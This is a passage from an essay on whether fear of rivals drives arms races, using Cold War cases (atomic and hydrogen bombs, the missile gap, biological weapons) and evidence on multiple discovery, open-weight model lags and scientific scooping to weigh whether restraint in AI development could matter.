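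Two other cases complicate his warning. The Soviet Union really was working on a hydrogen bomb when the United States decided to build one. And in the 1970s Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme partly because they didn't believe the Americans had given theirs up.

### The German bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to urge President Roosevelt to act. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

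In June 1942 Germany decided not to try to build an atomic bomb, so for the next three years the Americans had no rival in the race for one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Stanford historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, also dates the decision to 1942.

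The scientists had good reasons to start work on the bomb, and Belfield accepts that they were arguably right given what they knew. Building a bomb needlessly would be expensive, but letting Hitler have the only one could be far worse. It is harder to explain why they carried on. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't going to get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, and the Americans didn't accept what they did hear.

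By late 1944 the news had reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there, and he was the only scientist to leave. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why, according to Daniel Ellsberg, whose memoir is one of Belfield's two main sources. His colleagues kept working even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Fear of Hitler had been needed to start the project, but by then the bomb had other uses. Truman wanted it to force Japan to surrender and, Holloway adds, thought it would help him deal with Stalin.

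Germany never responded, but the scientists who had feared a nuclear race with it helped to start one with the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb project was small until August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme. He told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, "Ask for whatever you like" (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Four years later, helped by secrets that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

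Belfield thinks it plausible that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this can only be a guess. Holloway counts the Soviet Union among three countries that decided to build a bomb during the war, so it might eventually have built one without an American bomb to copy.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither committee, a group of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. With enough missiles, the Soviets could destroy most of America's bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back.

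Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, where he worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the predictions that different parts of the American government made in 1960 about how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready to launch.

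| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Soviet Union actually had about four intercontinental missiles in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. These figures come from Ellsberg, who attributed them to a secret intelligence estimate of June 1961. He seems to have been mistaken about the document. Officials wrote, in records the State Department has since published, that the June estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers and was probably too high. They revised it in another *National Intelligence Estimate* later that year and concluded that the Soviets would have to rely mostly on bombers and submarines to attack the United States. The missile gap was imaginary in either case, but American intelligence took longer to discover this than Ellsberg remembered.

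The Soviets had encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Eisenhower doubted the boast because photographs from American spy planes showed no sign of a fast-growing missile force. But the photographs were secret and covered only part of the country. John F. Kennedy accused Eisenhower of complacency and succeeded him as president in 1961.

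According to Holloway, the United States had 203 ICBMs by 1962 and the Soviet Union had 36. Belfield thinks fear of a missile gap may have brought the American missiles forward by about five years. That fear can't explain why the United States wanted ICBMs in the first place, because by Belfield's timeline the Americans had already tried and failed to launch one in June 1957, before the Soviet test. The fear better explains how many they built and how quickly.

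In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Nobody could have prepared such a test in nine days, although Belfield describes it as a response to the speech. The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 are a more convincing example of a Soviet response to being behind. Holloway thinks Khrushchev wanted to defend Cuba but probably cared more about improving his weak position against the United States.

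In March 1963 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, though their *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) described the Soviets as "far from willing" to accept inferiority. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. The Soviets now had the huge force that Americans had feared in 1958, and they had built it after the Americans built theirs. This case is the most like Merton's bank, but the match is imperfect because the Soviet leaders had also been humiliated over Cuba, and they might have wanted a large missile force eventually whatever the Americans did.

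### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in a fuel such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In October 1945 Edward Teller, its leading American advocate, wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes the letter.

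The hydrogen bomb race is the hardest to blame on mistaken beliefs, because Teller was largely right about the Soviets. A Soviet group had been working on the bomb since June 1948, according to sakharov.space, a site about the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov.

The Americans didn't know this in August 1949, when the first Soviet atomic test made it urgent to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to make an all-out effort. In its report that October, the committee gave such an effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all eight members present opposed it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

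Six of them, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They argued that building it wouldn't stop the Soviets from doing the same, and that America's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if they did. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, thought the president should declare it wrong to develop the weapon and invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build it.

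Fermi and Rabi's proposal didn't require anyone to trust Stalin. The committee believed nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a test from outside the Soviet Union. If the Soviets broke the pledge, the Americans would still have their atomic bombs and could start work on a hydrogen bomb.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that he had found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that if the United States decided on its own not to develop the weapon, that would not stop others. On 31 January 1950 Truman discussed the matter with his three chosen advisers for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" but not whether they might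 agree not to. All three advisers nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

### What Stalin would have done

Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought American restraint would have failed. Soviet leaders, he argued, would have seen a renunciation, whether temporary or permanent, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and taken advantage of it in both cases, as quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal to seek an agreement. According to Amok Dispatch's summary of his book on the Soviet bomb, Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

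Sakharov's opinion is valuable because he later campaigned against nuclear tests and had no wish to flatter the Soviet government. But he spent those years in a secret weapons laboratory and didn't take part in Stalin's decisions. He may also have wanted to believe that his work had been necessary. In *Sakharov in His Own Words*, his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev found that he looked back on the work with "a sense of patriotic justification" and felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer.

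Even if Stalin had ignored American restraint, the United States might not have lost much. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, worked out what would probably have happened. The real sequence was as follows:

- In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a force of 10 megatons, about a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs. That month it also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton.
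- In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that was partly thermonuclear but no more powerful than the big American atomic bomb.
- In November 1955 the Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb.

York then supposed that the Americans had held back and the Soviets hadn't. The Soviet test of 1953 would have alarmed Washington into a crash programme, which he estimated would have produced an American hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. At worst, the two countries would have drawn level, and the United States would still have had far more atomic bombs. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because without the American test of 1952 they wouldn't have known that a much better design existed.

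There is some evidence that the Soviets paid attention to what the Americans did. In October 1945, days after a physicist in Birmingham said publicly that far more powerful bombs were possible, Soviet intelligence prepared to question the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about them. A month after the American test in 1952, the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria ordered his physicists to make every effort to finish their own design. The Americans probably made the Soviet programme more urgent, though they didn't cause it.

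York thought there was much less than an even chance that restraint would have prevented the hydrogen bomb or delayed it for long, but he still thought restraint was worth the risk. Bundy agreed with him about the technology but not the politics, since a president who held back and then saw the Soviets succeed would have suffered serious political damage. Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but regretted that nobody had offered Truman a test ban as a third. The ban would have had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to make the bomb.

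Sakharov was probably right that a good example wouldn't have moved Stalin. Fermi and Rabi were relying instead on Stalin knowing that a test would give him away and bring the Americans back into the race. That might not have stopped him either, especially as he could have done everything short of a test in secret. But the American government never found out whether it would, because it treated a rival who could build the bomb as certain to build it.

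### A renunciation that Moscow didn't believe

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The government destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a convention banning such weapons. Belfield writes that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The United States didn't restart its programme, but the Soviet Union, partly because of these beliefs, broke the convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

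The United States gave up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union kept making them, which supports people who expect restraint to fail. But the Soviets apparently didn't believe that the Americans had stopped, so the case can't show what they would have done if they had believed it. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so Nixon had no good way to prove that he hadn't kept some. An AI developer that says it is training its models more slowly has a similar problem proving it.

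The Soviet fear may also have been partly an excuse. Belfield notes that the officials, officers and factories involved in the programme had a stake in its growth and lobbied for it. A reader of his essay mentions that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the need to ban germ warfare, which the Japanese took as a sign that the West already had such weapons.

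### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, and that August all but France agreed to test only underground. In 1968 countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which those without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them.

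Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the original four. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Kennedy's warning that nuclear weapons would spread looks like a self-defeating prophecy. Many countries could have built a bomb, and had a reason to if they expected their neighbours to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave each of them some assurance that the others would hold back, and inspectors gave them a way to check. Supporters of the treaty point out that it has outlasted the Cold War and that nearly every country belongs to it.

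Sceptics reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly recorded decisions governments had made for other reasons. They argue that most of its members never wanted the bomb or couldn't have afforded it. Countries that wanted the bomb could refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or join and later leave, as North Korea did. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear plans.

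Both explanations are probably partly true, and they are hard to separate because the United States could apply pressure more easily once it had a treaty to cite. Kennedy's forecast may also have been wrong from the start. It was based largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and Truman had likewise inferred intention from ability in 1950. Kennedy had also been badly wrong about the missile gap. But he presented his forecast as something that would happen unless governments acted, which gave them a reason to act, while Truman's advisers had given him no such reason.

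### Why the programmes outlasted the beliefs

Neither the Manhattan Project nor the missile programme slowed down when the facts about the rival became available. One explanation is that few people heard them. Belfield says that the 1961 missile estimate was classified above Top Secret, and that officials had ignored the Army and Navy analysts whose lower figures were closer to the truth. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates. The Air Force made the highest forecasts and would also get most of the new missiles.

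People who did know the facts could risk their careers by objecting. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him. The chairman of the hearing board dismissed that charge, but he also said that anyone advising on such matters should sincerely believe the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". By that standard, an adviser who had doubts about an arms race could lose access to the evidence about it.

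Besides fearing for their jobs, the scientists were drawn to the technical work itself, and no information about the Soviets would have removed that attraction. Oppenheimer testified that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and worry about what to do with it afterwards. He said he couldn't imagine his committee writing the same report in 1949 if it had known about the much better design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951.

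Governments do sometimes end weapons programmes. Nixon ended the biological weapons programme despite opposition from people who worked in it. In March 1961 Kennedy cancelled a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which had cost about $1 billion over nearly 15 years. Its supporters had claimed that the Soviets were ahead. But the aircraft had little prospect of working, so cancelling it meant giving up much less than cancelling the atomic bomb in 1944 would have.

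Timing probably matters a lot. Germany made its decision six months before the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. If the Americans had learned of it then, they could have slowed down before building most of their factories. Belfield therefore wants anyone who proposes a crash programme for AGI to find out first whether a rival has one, for instance by tracking computing power, government spending and top researchers who suddenly stop publishing. This may be harder than counting missiles. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), he and Christian Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake advances in AI and that others might then spend heavily trying to match them.

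Belfield admits that he chose his cases because they illustrate his point. He also mentions another that fits it, the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had only 30 of the model in question, and it couldn't reach the American mainland.

But governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1945 many Western politicians and officers thought the Soviets too backward to build an atomic bomb soon, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, and the Soviet test in 1949 came several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. Most American atomic scientists had predicted four or five years, though, York writes, and it took four years and six weeks. Belfield doesn't know which mistake is more common and would like somebody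 to find out. He suspects that governments overestimate their rivals more often, because they prefer to err on the side of caution and because the people who build weapons get more money when the enemy looks strong.

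## Does simultaneous discovery show that advanced AI is inevitable?

Even if no rival is racing, people may think that advanced AI is bound to come, because inventions often seem to appear once the conditions for them exist, whoever is working on them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people independently make the same finding or invention at about the same time. If most inventions happen this way, an inventor who holds back changes little except who gets the patent, because someone else will soon invent the same thing.

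Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan each patented an electric lamp in 1879. According to an article in The Psychologist, this looks like good evidence of inevitability because, if either man had never been born, the world would apparently have got the lamp from the other.

### What the lists of multiples show

In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the paper for being imprecise about what counted as the same discovery. Broad descriptions make matches easy to find, since far more people can claim to have invented "the steamboat" than any particular engine.

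In 1961, Robert Merton, who had earlier coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", suggested that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him, and that only those made by a single person need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished when he died. Other scientists made the same discoveries without having seen his work, which is unusually good evidence that they made them independently. But rediscovery can take decades. Cavendish had found a version of Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm didn't publish it until 1827.

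In a later paper, Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing out multiple discoveries "time and again" for a century and a half, so the idea of multiple discovery had apparently also been discovered independently more than once.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in the late 1970s that chance could produce similar lists. Suppose that 100 discoveries are within reach and that scientists make 100 successful attempts, each at a discovery picked at random. On average, 37 of the discoveries will have one discoverer, 18 will have two, 6 will have three and 2 will have four or more. Nobody will find the other 37, so no historian could list them. But a historian could compile an impressive list of 26 multiples, most of them pairs, even though none of those discoveries was destined to happen.

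The number of discoveries missed depends on how many attempts people make. If they make an average of m attempts per discovery, the share that nobody finds is e^−m. Out of 100 discoveries, they would miss 61 if they made 50 attempts instead of 100. If they made 300, they would miss only 5, so any one discovery would be close to inevitable, but only because people kept trying.

### How independent the inventors were

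Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, concluded in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that almost all significant new technologies are invented at about the same time by two or more teams working independently. In some of his own examples, the teams were less independent than that. As the law blog Written Description (2011) summarises his account, Edison found a better filament for a lamp that Sawyer and Mann had developed, and they had built on other people's work. Without Sawyer and Mann's work, Edison might have taken longer.

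Howells and Katznelson disputed Lemley's history more generally, calling his scholarship "unreliable" on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011). In his reply, *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley described inventors as "both building on and racing against each other". This describes AI companies well, but it weakens the argument for inevitability, since an inventor who builds on a rival's work isn't simply a substitute for that rival.

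In *Idea twins*, Bikard (2020) looked for modern cases more systematically. He searched for pairs of scientific papers that other papers regularly cite together in the same parenthesis, which suggests that scientists credit both with the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs, and journals had often printed the two papers back to back. Simultaneous discoveries do still happen, then, but his method detects only papers with enough citations, and it can't show what share of all discoveries have a twin.

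Other evidence suggests the share is small. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming they were on average halfway through those projects, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. Patent data suggest a much lower rate. Until 2013, the American patent office held a special proceeding when two inventors claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, a period in which inventors filed millions of successful applications.

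Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54% to 67%. During the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart, some problems did remain unsolved that long. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

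More people look for important ideas, so the yearly chance that someone publishes one is higher. If that chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a good chance several people will find an idea if they can see in advance that it will be important. He is much less confident about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

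AI is clearly among the ideas that people expect to be important, so the history of invention gives some support to the claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI. But this assumes that many people keep trying, and they try partly because they expect to succeed. Examples of multiple discovery can't show what would happen if that effort shrank, because they all come from fields in which people were trying.

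### When an attempt costs billions

Most of the famous simultaneous discoveries were also inexpensive. Darwin and Wallace needed time, specimens and patience. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and electricity, which a company has to persuade investors or a government to pay for.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a thousand people could each invent a new kind of lamp, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. At least one will almost certainly succeed this year, even if one of them gives up. Then suppose only four companies can afford to try to build an advanced AI system, and each has a 20% chance of success each year. The chance that at least one succeeds this year is 59%. If one company drops out, the chance falls to 49% and the average wait rises from about 1.7 years to 2.0, so the system still arrives, but about four months later on average.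 If all four drop out, it doesn't arrive until someone else can afford to try.

The example assumes that the companies decide independently, but they watch one another, so one company's exit might encourage the others to leave or to grab its share of the market. It also assumes that the number of companies stays at four. An expensive project is easier to stop than a cheap one because fewer companies can afford it, but as chips and training methods improve, forty companies may be able to afford in a few years what only four can afford today.

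For now, the means to build advanced AI are concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Knowledge spreads much more easily than data centres do. Wartime Germany, for example, knew the physics needed for an atomic bomb but couldn't spare the workers and materials to build one.

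### How quickly others match the leaders

Someone who thinks restraint is pointless can reply that AI companies catch up with each other in months. The best measurements of this come from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters, or weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap hasn't shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B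 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older models and gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, reports a lag of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but only four to six on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag. A company may also have a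 strong model for months before releasing it, so none of these figures measures the distance to the best model in existence.

Each of these lags is measured from the day a leader succeeded, so they don't show that others would have reached the same point a few months later if the leaders had stopped. Suppose a follower can match any model within four months of its release, but would need 24 months to get there alone. If the leader releases its model now, the follower catches up in month 4. If the leader waits a year, the follower catches up in month 16, so the leader's delay also delays the follower by a year. The follower gets there first only if the leader waits more than two years.

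An observer would see the same four-month lag whether the follower, working alone, would have needed five months or ten years. The measurements therefore show that a leader can't keep its advantage for long, but they don't show that its restraint would change nothing.

### Copying and independent discovery

How long a follower would need on its own depends on how much it takes from the leader. One way to take from a leader is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to know how the strong model works, but the strong model has to exist first. For example, DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models, which it had made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers.

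Followers also read what leaders publish. In a 2017 paper that any competitor could use, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Ilya Sutskever did when he left Google to help found OpenAI. Even a company that learns no technical details from a release learns that such a system can be built, and so where to spend its money, much as the Soviets did from the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

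This is closer to Lemley's picture of inventors who build on each other's work while they race than to the textbook story of Edison and Swan. A leading company therefore partly sets the pace of the companies behind it. If it slowed down, they would have fewer of its outputs to train on and fewer of its methods to borrow.

It is uncertain how much followers would slow down if the leader stopped. Developers seldom disclose everything they trained a model on, and they do their own research too, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Kimi's short lag comes from copying. Followers that had relied on copying might also start doing more of the work themselves.

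The leading AI companies are a better case for independent discovery. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top spot on Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to them than it had been since February. These companies keep their weights secret and have enough researchers and chips to do without each other's models. If one of them stopped, the other two would probably reach the next level of capability without much delay. This is a reason to doubt that restraint by one company would have much effect, but it doesn't cast the same doubt on restraint by all three.

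### The cost of coming second

If companies catch up within months, how much they lose by being second also matters. Nobody has good figures for this in AI, but economists have them for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. Two teams can therefore finish the same protein without knowing about each other. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

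They compared the winners with the teams that got "scooped", meaning a rival published first. They also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect to happen to their own paper.

| | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

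Scientists expected to be scooped about nine times as often as they were, and to lose almost three times as many citations as they did. The scooped paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

The fear has some basis, though. A scooped paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations for their later work, or 34% fewer if they were early in their careers. Papers that came out within a month of each other did equally well, but one that came out eight months later received about half as many citations as the first.

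Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet finished when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after finishing, often added more proteins, and wrote more about what the proteins do. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar, already solved structure, and the winner had just published one. So even in a secretive field, the teams that came second used the winner's work.

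### What the fear of rivals does to the work

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined how competition affects speed and quality. They used what scientists knew before starting to predict how many citations each protein would attract, then compared proteins near the top of the ranking with those near the bottom. The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of quality.

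Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. On the least promising proteins, these groups and ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality. On the most promising ones, the ordinary laboratories did lower-quality work. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition made scientists finish the promising structures over four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this conservative, because the government-funded groups may have felt some competition too.

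They then ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how much competition each one believed a project faced. Those who believed there was a lot of competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. A survey is weaker evidence than behaviour in a laboratory, but this one isolates the effect of belief, which the protein data alone can't do.

Together, the two papers describe a fear that is only partly self-fulfilling. Scientists who overestimate the danger from rivals have a reason to hurry and check less, so they behave as if they were in a close race. But the rivals they imagine seldom appear, and their chance of being scooped stays far lower than they expect. Similarly, an AI developer could cut its safety testing because of a competitor that was a year behind or wasn't trying to build the same thing.

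AI companies may have better reasons than biologists to fear coming second. They compete for customers and investment as well as credit, and a company that gets a strong AI first might use it to extend its lead. They can also see each other's released models, whereas the biologists usually learned about a rival only when it was too late. No one has compared how much AI developers expect to lose by coming second with how much they actually lose.

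Mistakes in structural biology are also easier to repair. Later teams eventually made up most of the quality lost to haste, usually by running entirely new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that these experiments have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty about the cost of each one. They conclude that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. An AI company can also often fix a model after releasing it, but not if the company has lost control of the model.

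## Does technology follow a path of its own, or the path people expect?

People who cite multiple discovery often hold the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and societies adapt to it. This view is called technological determinism, and most historians of technology now reject its simple form. Two more careful versions are harder to dismiss because neither depends on what anyone believes about AI.

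### The order of inventions

One argument that technology follows its own path is based on the order in which inventions appear. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that any society that develops its technology has to pass through the same stages, from the hand mill to the steam mill, then hydroelectric power, then nuclear power. His evidence was that different people often make the same discovery independently, that technology seldom leaps ahead (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can often predict its general direction decades in advance.

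He thought the order was fixed because people can't build what they don't understand, and because they need industries able to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. AI has a similar history. Researchers had the basic idea of a neural network by the 1950s, but they couldn't train large ones until the video game industry had paid for fast graphics chips.

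Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the question and that it is easy to look back at a sequence and assume it had to happen. He also thought that society's rewards steer invention. The French and then the English tried making machines from interchangeable parts, but the method caught on only in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

The next step in a technology can look natural in one country and not in another. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, describe how the German chemical company I. G. Farben went from making ammonia to making wood alcohol and then petrol from coal, using similar methods each time. The American company Du Pont also moved from ammonia to wood alcohol, but did not go on to petrol. Germany wanted its own supply of fuel in case of war, and the United States was in a very different position.

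A fixed order of development also doesn't determine its timing. Fast chips had to come before large AI models, but that doesn't determine how soon the models had to follow or whether anyone had to pay for them. Heilbroner himself thought determinism applied to a particular period, when markets and science were pushing technology forward and governments had barely learned to guide it.

### Competition as a filter

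Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered a different argument in 2015. In his account, military and economic competition between societies keeps technology on a narrow path. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Societies adopt or decline new technology for all sorts of reasons, including religion, habit and luck.
2. Some of it makes a society richer or better at fighting.
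3. Societies that declined it lose wars, lose trade or copy their rivals in time.
4. Eventually, nearly every society that is left has it.

Conquest and economic decline affect societies regardless of what people expected, so this is probably the best case for inevitability that doesn't depend on belief. But it holds only if the technology gives a real advantage and competition is intense enough to make rejecting it very damaging. Dafoe also emphasises scale. Competition may leave societies little choice over centuries and continents, but people's decisions can matter a great deal within one company over a few years.

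A country under weak pressure can neglect a technology for a long time. Tokugawa Japan was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, and its rulers restricted guns and did little to improve them for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. The Soviet Union was under much more pressure, but even there the pressure worked slowly. MacKenzie and Wajcman explain that Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting quarterly output targets, so stopping to retool for a new product was risky and brought little benefit. Reforms in 1965 made this worse, and innovation slowed further. The slowdown contributed to the country's collapse, but only a quarter of a century later.

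AI seems to meet Dafoe's conditions fairly well, since it is useful to armies and businesses and powerful countries are competing over it. A country that refused to use AI at all would probably fall behind over several decades. This supports the claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually. It gives less support to the claim that rivals won't respond to restraint, because an agreement between the main competitors would weaken the competitive pressure to develop AI.

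The filter also can't explain much about decisions that companies make in months. No country has yet collapsed because it trained its models too slowly. Developers and governments hurry because they expect to lose if they don't. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who reject determinism, agree that the threat of war forces technical change, "with defeat the anticipated punishment for those who are left behind". But these expectations can be wrong, as the Americans' were about Soviet missiles. And if a technology threatens everyone, competition can reward the country that builds it first until the disaster happens.

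### Promises that turn into requirements

Sociologists who study expectations have a rival explanation for why technology seems to follow a path. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. To win support, engineers describe something that might be possible. Once somebody funds the work, the engineers have to deliver it, so they turn the vague promise into specifications and deadlines. Competitors hear about the project and feel they need a similar one. Van Lente later developed the idea with Arie Rip.

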